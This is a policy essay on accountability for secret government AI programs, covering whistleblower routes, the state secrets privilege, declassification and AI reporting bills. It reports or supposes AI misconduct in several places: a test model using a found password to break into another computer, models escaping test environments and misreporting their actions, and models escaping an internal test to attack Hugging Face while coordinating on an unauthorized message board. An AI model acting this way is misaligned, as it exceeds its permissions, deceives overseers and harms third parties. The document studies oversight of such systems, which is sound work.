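California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Late amendments limited this protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who found a hidden test result while repairing a server might therefore not qualify. Congress could also suspend the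 protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years.

Neither measure would do much for people who report problems in classified work. California cannot authorize anyone to give its attorney general classified federal information. The federal bill might help a company engineer who lost a job after going to an inspector general, but it is an employment law and would not give anyone a new right to receive classified information. An engineer in a secret program would still need to report through the 1998 route.

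### The security case for narrow channels

Agencies have good reasons to limit whom a worried employee may tell. An engineer in one compartment sees only part of the program and may not know that another team has already fixed the fault. A complaint about a failed hacking test may also contain a working attack, and a congressional office without secure computers would be an easy target for a foreign spy. Inspectors general have secure offices and can check a claim before it spreads. Many of the documents that Edward Snowden leaked had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and no agency could safely accept leaks like his as a normal way to complain.

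Narrow reporting channels protect secrets only if employees trust them. Edward Snowden later said that Thomas Drake's treatment influenced his decision to go to the press. Agencies therefore have a security interest in making the lawful channels fast and protecting the people who use them.

### A missing test result, day by day

Suppose an engineer for an NSA contractor works in a compartmented AI program. In one safety test, the model was supposed to examine a single computer but used a password it found there to break into another. The engineer discovers that managers left this result out of a report to the intelligence committees, and complains to the NSA's inspector general that day. The inspector general must pass urgent concerns to the Defense Department's inspector general within seven days. A week after the complaint, the agency starts using the model for 10,000 tasks a day to look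 for weaknesses in foreign networks and its own.

| Day | Latest lawful step | How it can stall | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The engineer files the complaint | The inspector general's staff may need admission to the compartment | 0 |
| 7 | The Defense Department's inspector general receives it, and the engineer confirms the intention to tell Congress | Without the confirmation, the 14 days do not begin | 0 |
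| 21 | The inspector general finds it credible | The inspector general may decide that the omission was an innocent mistake | 140,000 |
| 28 | The defense secretary forwards it to the committees | The secretary may refuse, and no court can intervene | 210,000 |
| 51 | The committees receive it, if the secretary is as late as Maguire was | The committees may need time to find someone who understands the test | 440,000 |

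If the model repeated the break-in once in every thousand tasks, it would have entered about 210 computers without permission by day 28 and 440 by day 51. If the program produces a new model every two months, the successor would be nearly finished by then, and the program might have trained it partly on the first model's work.

The engineer could instead tell a manager, who could correct the report the same afternoon but has no deadline and may be the person who removed the result. The engineer could also go straight to the intelligence community's inspector general, which would save the first week. If that inspector general rejected the complaint on day 14, the engineer could ask to approach the committees directly. Under section 306, the security guidance would arrive by day 21, but under current law it could take months.

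If the program were a military special access program outside the intelligence agencies, the urgent-concern procedure might not apply. The Defense Department's inspector general could still investigate, but the investigation would have no deadline. After finding a flagrant problem, the inspector general could send Congress a report through the secretary within seven days. If the program were also waived, only a few committee leaders would be entitled to hear about it.

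None of these routes stops the agency from using the model while officials consider the complaint. Congress could require a short suspension once an inspector general finds that a complaint about a missing safety test is credible. The same requirements for written reasons and a named official would apply as for an evaluator's hold. In the engineer's case, this would stop the model by day 21 without telling anyone new about the program. Letting the inspector general suspend the model as soon as the complaint arrived could stop it before its first task, but would also let one mistaken or malicious employee halt an urgent operation.

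## Keeping a route to the courts

A complaint to an inspector general may stop a dangerous model, but it does not compensate anyone the model has already harmed. To get compensation, an injured person normally has to sue and prove what happened. If the evidence is classified, the government can ask the judge to exclude it under the state secrets privilege.

### Who may claim the privilege, and what a judge may read

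The modern rules for the state secrets privilege come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. An AI company therefore could not use the privilege to hide embarrassing logs or waive it to clear its name.

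The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the government's claim of privilege. But if the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies however much the plaintiff needs the evidence.

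When the government successfully claims the state secrets privilege, the court normally excludes the evidence and the case continues without it. The case ends if the plaintiffs cannot prove their claims without that evidence, if the exclusion deprives the defendant of a valid defense, or if any trial would endanger the secret. An older rule stops some cases at the outset. In *Totten v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court threw out a suit for payment under a contract to spy for the Union in the Civil War, because the contract was itself a secret.

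Lower courts have often blurred this distinction by dismissing suits whose whole subject they considered secret. Fisher recounts that in May 2006 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen who said the CIA had abducted and mistreated him. The dismissal kept him from trying to prove his case with evidence that was already public.

### The Waycross crash and the widows' suit

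On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The Air Force first argued that its regulations kept such reports private. When the trial judge rejected this argument, the secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, and offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified.

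The judge ordered the government to show him the report so that he could check the claim. The government refused, so he treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him. In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to three without reading the report. It reasoned that a report on a plane testing secret equipment might well mention the equipment, and that the widows should have accepted the offer to question the survivors.

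They did so after the ruling and then settled for $170,000. The survivors could describe the fire but might not have known what the mechanics had failed to do.

### What the accident report contained

Judy Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash. In February 2000 she searched the internet for "B29 + accident" and found a man selling old Air Force accident reports, which had been open to the public since 1996. She paid $63 for 220 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. She had hoped to learn about her father's secret work but found almost nothing about it. According to the report, the pilot shut down the wrong engine, and maintenance staff had not installed heat shields to prevent engine fires. The encyclopedia article *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the plane was "not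 considered safe for flight" because nobody had carried out two technical orders.

In 2003 the families asked the Supreme Court to undo its decision. They argued that the Air Force had committed a fraud that "cheated three struggling widows and their children" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2003), but did not challenge the privilege itself. The Court refused to hear the case. The families then sued in a lower court for more than $1 million, the difference between the award and the settlement plus interest.

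The government answered that the report did contain secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Herring v. United States*, the report named the electronics squadron that ran the project and disclosed that the work needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. These details could have led a spy to Project Banshee, an attempt to build a pilotless missile. The department also argued that Finletter had claimed privilege over the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment. The widows' own lawyers had read his claim that way in their original brief to the Supreme Court.

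The Third Circuit decided *Herring v. United States* (2005) on that last point. It required proof of an intentional fraud on the court, and held that there was none if the Air Force's statements had a reasonable truthful meaning. It found such a meaning in their reference to the plane's "operation or performance". The court did not decide whether the report contained real secrets about the equipment. It added that judges could hardly tell which trivial details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. In 2006, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

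The families have the stronger argument about what they needed to know. The Soviet Union had kept three B-29s that landed there in 1944 and was flying its own copies by 1947, so it already knew the bomber's basic performance. The squadron's name and its link to a missile project may have been worth protecting, but neither explained the fire. A judge who read the report in private could have removed those details and given the widows the findings on maintenance.

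The ruling also had a lasting influence. The government invoked the privilege five times between 1953 and 1970 and 50 times between 1970 and 1994, by the Los Angeles Times' count.

### Burning waste at a secret Nevada base

In 1994, former workers at an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, and the widows of two others went to court. They said the base had burned toxic waste in open pits and the smoke had made the workers ill. They sued partly to find out what was in the smoke, so that doctors could treat the illnesses. They accused the Air Force of breaking hazardous waste law and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the base.

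The EPA inspected the base after the suits began, and in August 1995 a judge ruled that the law required the agency to publish its findings unless the president exempted the base. The following month, President Clinton exempted it from any waste law that would require it to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. He and his successors kept renewing the exemption.

The Air Force secretary claimed the privilege in the other suit, arguing that facts about the base's waste could reveal the work done there. That is plausible, because a chemist could learn something about the composition of a stealth aircraft's coatings from their residues. The judge dismissed the suit, and in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) an appeals court upheld the dismissal because any trial would have risked exposing the secrets. The workers knew where they had been, when, and what the smoke had looked like, but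 someone harmed by secret software might know nothing comparable.

### The A-12 contractors and the decisions of 2022

Secrecy can deny large companies a ruling too. When the Navy canceled the A-12 attack plane contract for default, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about building stealth aircraft. Witnesses began to reveal military secrets when lawyers questioned them, and the courts decided that they could not hear this defense without risking more disclosures. The government wanted back about $1.35 billion it had already paid, and the companies wanted another $1.2 billion.

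In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents a court from hearing a plausible defense to a claim, the court should not enforce the claim. It left the disputed money with whoever held it on the day the contractors sued. The contractors settled in 2014 by giving the Navy aircraft and credits worth about $400 million. In a similar dispute over a secret AI contract, whichever side held the money might keep it, whatever caused the model to fail.

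Two decisions in March 2022 strengthened the government's ability to keep secrets out of court. In the first, *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner whom the CIA had waterboarded wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had held him in Poland. The Supreme Court nevertheless let the government refuse to confirm the location, because confirmation by insiders could damage cooperation with foreign intelligence services in a way that press reports do not. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, suspected that the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. Under this ruling, even if a newspaper revealed that a secret AI model had caused an accident, the government could still refuse to confirm it in court.

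The next day the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*, a suit by three Muslim men from California who said that the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. They relied on a surveillance law that tells judges to review certain secret evidence in private. The Court held unanimously that this law did not displace the state secrets privilege, but it did not decide whether the privilege required dismissing the case. If Congress wants judges to examine the logs of a secret AI system, it will have to say expressly that their review replaces the privilege.

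### A patient harmed by a classified model

Suppose a classified model searching foreign networks for weaknesses enters an American hospital's computers by mistake and corrupts the medication records. A patient then receives a dangerous dose. The hospital would probably find signs of a break-in and blame criminals, so the patient might sue the hospital without suspecting that a government model was involved.

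Even a patient who suspected one would have to establish standing, the right to bring a case, by showing a concrete injury traceable to the defendant that a court can remedy. The overdose is clearly a concrete injury, but the evidence linking it to the model is inside the program. People who merely fear that a secret system has harmed them would have even more trouble establishing standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who believed the NSA was intercepting their calls lacked standing because they could not show that it was.

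The patient would next need the logs, and two earlier suits suggest that the government might block the case at this point. In 1987 Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark. Their families sued the companies responsible for the ship's missile defenses, and the government used the privilege to end the case. In early 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times, it used the privilege to end a suit by an engineer who alleged that a contractor had submitted false test results for an antimissile vehicle. Logs of a model's attack on a hospital would show how it breaks into networks, so the government would have at least as good a reason to withhold them.

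Finally, the patient would have to find a defendant without immunity. The federal government can be sued only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress has allowed suits for ordinary negligence but not for harm from officials' policy choices. That exclusion does not apply when an official breaks a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that regulators had allegedly licensed without the required test data. A rule that no model may operate without certain safety tests would therefore help people harmed by an untested model to sue, whereas a rule that left the decision to managers would probably protect the government.

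Suing the developer might be easier. Military contractors usually escape liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. This defense may not apply to a model, because much of its behavior comes from training rather than from precise specifications. But the developer could argue that it needed secret evidence to defend itself, and a judge might dismiss the case for that reason.

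Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, got past most of these obstacles but still lost. In 2004 Treasury officials accidentally gave its lawyers a top secret document that apparently showed the NSA had listened to their calls. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that they could not use the document or their memory of it. They then won with public evidence, and a judge awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each. In 2012 the appeals court reversed the award because Congress had not waived the government's immunity.

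### The Legion LegalTech suit

When the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the people affected at least knew what had happened to them. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, used Fable 5 in its drafting and case management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them directly. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the directive.

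Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, so it could show a judge a direct injury. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion also argued the order went beyond export control law. This argument mattered because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit legal group. The government also had not published the order.

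The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company then dropped the case. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, announced the outcome in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

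The suit apparently ended without a ruling on that question or on whether the government could keep its evidence secret. Courts sometimes rule on a dispute that has already ended if similar disputes are likely to recur and to end before a court can decide them. But Legion would have had to show that it could reasonably expect the same treatment again, and it had its software back. A government that lifts each restriction within a few weeks could avoid a ruling for years. The lawsuit may have hastened the end of the controls, but outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Anthropic was already negotiating with officials.

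### Making the privilege fairer

The most direct remedy would be for judges to read the evidence before accepting a claim of secrecy. Fisher (2006) argued in *The state secrets privilege is too easy to abuse* that they should insist on doing so. In August 2007 the American Bar Association asked Congress to pass a law on the privilege in civil cases, according to *Congressional Access to National Security Information* (2008). Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill, which Fisher supported in testimony, but it never passed. Congress can rewrite a rule of evidence that judges created. It may have less freedom if the privilege comes partly from the president's constitutional authority, as some argue in the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege and Other Limits on Litigation Involving Classified Information*.

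Having the judge read the evidence privately would have worked well in *Reynolds*, where the evidence was a report in plain English. A judge could not read millions of pages of model logs, but judges can appoint experts. In a newspaper's suit for records of the failed 1980 hostage rescue in Iran, a judge appointed a lawyer with a security clearance to sample and sort the secret documents. An AI case would need someone who could also run the model and test whether it behaved as the plaintiff alleged.

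Private reading also excludes the plaintiff's side. Lawyers with clearances already see secret evidence on behalf of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, though they may not discuss it with their clients. British courts use a similar system in some civil cases, with a government-vetted "special advocate" who generally cannot consult the client after seeing the secret material. Such a lawyer can challenge a misleading summary, but cannot ask the client whether a detail in it is false. This would matter little to the patient in the hospital example, because the dispute would be about what the model did, but it could matter a great deal to a fired engineer. An agency could also block a lawyer by refusing a clearance or denying a need to know, so the court would need the power to overrule it.

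Criminal courts have used unclassified substitutes for classified evidence since the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. The government can offer a summary of a classified document or admit what the document would prove. If the judge finds the substitute unfair and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charges. In the hospital case, an adequate substitute might be one sentence admitting that a government model had altered the patient's records without authorization, leaving out how the model gained access.

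In civil cases the government has little reason to offer such a sentence, because it often wins when the evidence is excluded. The trial judge in *Reynolds* dealt with this by treating negligence as proved. The Supreme Court objected that Congress had not consented to liability on those terms, so Congress could consent now. A statute could let a judge presume against the government when it refuses to provide both the evidence and a fair substitute. The government would then sometimes pay for harm it had not caused, but it could still keep the secret.

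Compensation without proof of fault avoids most of this. The programs for radiation victims work roughly this way, and a 2021 law lets the CIA and the State Department pay employees for unexplained brain injuries without establishing what caused them. A fund for people harmed by secret AI could pay the patient within months. It would do less to encourage care, particularly if the money came from a general account instead of the program's own budget. It also wouldn't publicly establish what went wrong.

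People can't claim from a fund if they don't know they qualify, so the program should have to report any harm to outsiders to its inspector general. The inspector general could then tell the hospital that a government system was responsible, without naming the model. A 2009 Justice Department policy took a small step in this direction. It provided for referring credible allegations of wrongdoing to an inspector general when the privilege would block a lawsuit. But the patient in this example didn't know whom to sue, and so would need the notice before any lawsuit began.

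## Reporting to the public and setting dates for declassification

Lawsuits and compensation funds help only people who suspect that a secret program has harmed them. Everyone else depends on what the government publishes. American law forces some disclosure by setting dates when classification expires, letting people request records sooner, and requiring agencies to publish reports.

### When secrets expire

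Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies information must also set a date or event for its release. If no earlier date fits, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Such a report written in 2026 about a secret model would be declassified at the end of 2051.

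Agencies can get approval to keep nine kinds of information secret for more than 25 years. These include anything that would identify a human source, help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, damage American code-breaking, or reveal current weaknesses in important systems. Most exemptions expire after 50 years. Nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act have no expiry date, so the 25-year rule would not open records of a model that a weapons laboratory had trained on bomb designs.

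The National Archives keeps only about 1 to 3 percent of federal records permanently, and agencies may destroy the rest on an approved schedule. If a program treated its test transcripts as temporary records, they could be destroyed before they were due to be declassified in 2051.

### Asking for records sooner

Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document before its declassification date. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which also hears challenges from insiders. The panel has released at least some text from more than two thirds of the documents it has decided on. People probably appeal their best cases, but the figure still suggests that agencies' first answers are too cautious. Some appeals wait for years, and the requester must be able to describe the document. Records created by the sitting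 president's staff and advisers are exempt from review, and this exemption might cover the Super Intelligence Force.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records by subject. An agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and requesters can sue. Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold classified records, but only if officials classified them properly under the executive order. Since 1974 judges have been able to read the records privately to check, though they usually accept an agency's sworn explanation. If a record's existence is secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one.

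Congress can also require a report "in unclassified form", usually with a classified annex, so that outsiders don't have to know what to ask for. A 2007 law, for example, makes the director of national intelligence publish the total national intelligence budget each year. The CIA had fought in court for years to keep such totals secret, but publishing them has caused no publicly known harm.

### The Energy Department's openness program

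On December 7, 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed that the United States had conducted 204 unannounced nuclear tests, nearly a fifth of its total. Seismologists had already detected many of them, so the Soviet Union probably knew about them before most Americans did. O'Leary also released figures on plutonium production and began opening the records on human radiation experiments.

In 1996 the department published an account of its plutonium over fifty years. It had made or acquired 111.4 metric tons and had 99.5 left. The difference included a 2.8-ton gap between the department's records and its measured stock, which officials attributed largely to measurement errors and material stuck in equipment. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, so the public had an interest in knowing the size of that gap.

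The program rightly kept warhead designs secret, but it also failed to declassify the size of the nuclear stockpile for years after 1961, which the government did not publish until 2010. It depended heavily on O'Leary, who left in January 1997. The following year Congress, worried that agencies were accidentally releasing nuclear secrets, ordered a careful search of records due for declassification. By the mid-2000s the department had surveyed roughly 200 million pages and found several thousand that should have stayed secret. The error rate was very low, but a single page can matter if it describes a weapon. The search also slowed the release of all the other records.

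### Surveillance court opinions and yearly statistics

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, also addressed the secret legal interpretations that Senator Wyden had been unable to describe. It requires the director of national intelligence to review every significant opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and publish as much as practicable. If nothing can be published, the attorney general must usually provide an unclassified summary.

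Some of these opinions have been very critical. In April 2017 the court complained of an "institutional lack of candor" at the NSA, which had been slow to report that its analysts were improperly searching for Americans' communications. The public could read that opinion within weeks. Another opinion, from April 2022, described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for protesters and political donors, but it took 13 months to appear. The 2015 law set no deadline for the declassification review, and in 2024 Congress added a limit of 180 days. Officials still decide which opinions count as significant and what to black out, and the government has argued that the law doesn't apply to opinions from before 2015.

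The intelligence agencies began publishing yearly surveillance statistics in 2014, and the 2015 law made most of them compulsory. According to these reports, the number of foreigners targeted under one major program rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 292,000 in 2024. The FBI's first published count of its searches for Americans in that program's data was up to 3.4 million for 2021. The count for 2022 was about 204,000. The FBI had begun tightening its search rules before the first count came out, so publication can't explain the whole drop.

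The FBI also changed how it counts searches, which lowered the 2022 figure to about 119,000 even though the searches themselves were the same. The agencies do not appear to have ever published an estimate of how many Americans' communications the program collects.

Accurate totals can also leave problems undetected. In May 2018, the yearly report showed that the NSA had collected 534 million call records in 2017, up from 151 million in 2016. Less than two months later, the agency announced that it was deleting all the call records it had collected since 2015 because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, a problem readers could not have discovered from the statistics.

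### Protect Democracy's requests for the AI framework

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests about the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House had shown to companies but would not publish. The requests went to the White House cyber and science offices, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text and legal basis, the names of the participants, and the terms on which they took part. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies find and fix software flaws.

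The cyber office replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The group sued all four agencies on September 1. It asked the court to order them to release the records or justify withholding them by September 30, when legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire. It argued that the records could be outdated within weeks, because developers released new models every few weeks or months and officials applied rules the public had not seen to each one.

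The science office soon produced 132 pages. AI critic Gary Marcus posted extracts and found nearly everything of interest blacked out, apart from the names of two senior officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

The cyber office answered for all four agencies on October 30, 84 days after the original request. It had found 30 records (60 pages) and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, and 28 were messages to AI companies specifying which "trusted partners" could have a model early. The only record on legal authority was a May draft of an executive order on AI security. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release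 Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal by early December.

The government mainly argues that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". But a White House official implied in August that the document was unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Protect Democracy points out that Executive Order 14409 made only the benchmarking secret, and the group isn't asking for that. The order doesn't stop officials from classifying the framework separately, though, and they may have done so after the request arrived. Executive Order 13526 allows classification after a request if nobody has properly made the information public and a senior official personally takes part in the decision. The government would then have to explain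 why it considered the framework so dangerous in October after showing it to technology companies in August.

It also claims privileges for presidential communications and internal deliberations. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also filed a FOIA request and called final decisions like the framework "textbook public records" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). A 2013 case gives him some support. In it, a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because it had circulated widely. But that directive was unclassified, so the precedent will help only if the national security claim fails.

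The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and thieves could also use a published list to work out where to look for an unreleased model. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would carry no such risk.

Some observers think the dispute is about very little. A columnist at Semafor compared AI safety to aviation in the 1920s and argued that the government isn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". On this view, officials do not know how to certify a model as safe, and the framework mainly gives them an early look at new hacking abilities, which they would reasonably keep private. The framework's length of seven pages is consistent with this view. But the 28 messages show that officials were already deciding who could use new models. If the framework contains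 little, publishing it would do little damage, and embarrassment is not a lawful reason to classify it.

### Reporting duties in AI bills

The most detailed proposal before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deployed it. Large developers would also have to publish an independent audit every year. All developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, to a new official in the Commerce Department.

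The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, which the June 12 directive to Anthropic did not do in any detail. Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year on how the secretary had used the power.

Much of this would not apply to a secret program. Developers could black out parts of their public reports for national security, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity". A company training a classified model for the Pentagon could probably publish a nearly empty report, and an agency that built its own model might not count as a developer.

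*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. The public would still depend on those legislators to pass the news on.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. One of its sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, the chairman of the main committee, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI safety proposal and said the vote might slip to 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer,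 but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

### A yearly report on a secret AI program

A short statute could require a secret AI program to publish an unclassified report every year, as Naval Reactors does on radiation. De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on the models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She would let classification protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The sample report below, for an invented program with invented numbers, also covers incidents, staffing and dissent.

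| Entry | Sample text |
| --- | --- |
| Models reviewed | Evaluators reviewed between 6 and 10 models. |
| Models delayed | Safety findings delayed three models. The longest delay was seven weeks. |
| Serious incidents | There were four. One model reached a computer outside its test environment, and three gave operators false accounts of their own actions. |
| Risks tested | Evaluators completed every test on the statutory list for all models but one. The intelligence committees have the details. |
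| Evaluator staff | The program had 24 full-time evaluators, nine of them employed by other bodies. |
| Disagreements | Evaluators objected in writing to five decisions. Managers changed two and overruled three. |

Agencies would object that a rival could use these entries. An exact count of models, compared from year to year, would show how fast the program was moving. Reporting a range instead mostly solves this, and technology companies already report secret surveillance orders in bands such as 0 to 499.

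A long delay might suggest that a model had shown a remarkable new ability. But the report would come out months later without naming the model, so a rival would learn little it could act on. If a program had completed only one or two models, it could combine two years' figures.

Publishing incident counts is safer than it looks, as a much fuller disclosure in 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had failed and how it would respond. The same day, according to Protect Democracy, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A classified program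 would have to withhold much of that detail, but disclosing that an escape had occurred would give an attacker nothing to copy.

The objection is strongest against reporting which risks were tested. If the report listed each test, a rival could see what the evaluators had missed and look for weaknesses there. The statute should therefore set a public list of dangers, and the program should report only whether it had tested for all of them, describing any gaps in a classified annex. If there were gaps, readers would know that some existed and could press the committees about them.

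Staff numbers would help an adversary least. A spy gains almost nothing from knowing that 24 people test the models, but voters would learn something important if the number were only three. Agencies might resist publishing a low number, mainly because it would embarrass them.

A count of disagreements also reveals little about a model. The more serious worry is that managers would press evaluators not to put objections in writing, to keep the published number low. An inspector general could interview a sample of evaluators each year and state whether the count seemed accurate.

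The inspector general should check the other figures too. Officials could lower the incident count by deciding that an escape was not serious, so the statute would need to define the terms. Whenever the program changes a definition, it should publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for a year so that readers don't mistake the change for an improvement.

### Release dates tied to events

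A yearly report gives totals, but researchers eventually need the records behind them. If a program replaces its model every two months, it will have produced 150 newer models by the time the first one's records are 25 years old. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later. If GPT-2 had been a classified project under the 25-year declassification rule, its records would open at the end of 2044.

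Some AI secrets stay sensitive for a long time. A recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous no matter how old the model that wrote it is, and a training method may be useful long after the first model trained with it is obsolete. A single shorter deadline for declassification would release such information too early and hold back simple incident summaries for too long.

Executive Order 13526 already lets officials tie declassification to an event instead of a date, so a program could adopt a schedule like this one in its classification guide without waiting for Congress.

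| Information | Event that releases it | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of a serious incident | The owners of affected systems fix the fault | 90 days after discovery |
| Outcome of a model's safety review | The model goes into use, or the program abandons it | 6 months after the review |
| Detailed safety results | Two newer models have replaced the model | 18 months after the test |
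| Test questions and methods of detecting deception | Evaluators stop using them | 3 years, unless still in use |
| Weights, weapon recipes and methods that make models more capable | An official finds that release is safe | None, but a new decision every 2 years |

The 90 days follow a common practice in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI took only about six weeks to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack.

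If a model's existence is secret, the outcome of its review could appear only in the yearly totals until the program acknowledged the model. A program might try to avoid an event that triggers declassification, for example by keeping an old model running on one computer so that nothing had formally replaced it. Final deadlines for declassification prevent this as long as extensions are hard to get. An official outside the program should have to approve each extension in writing, and the yearly report should include the number approved.
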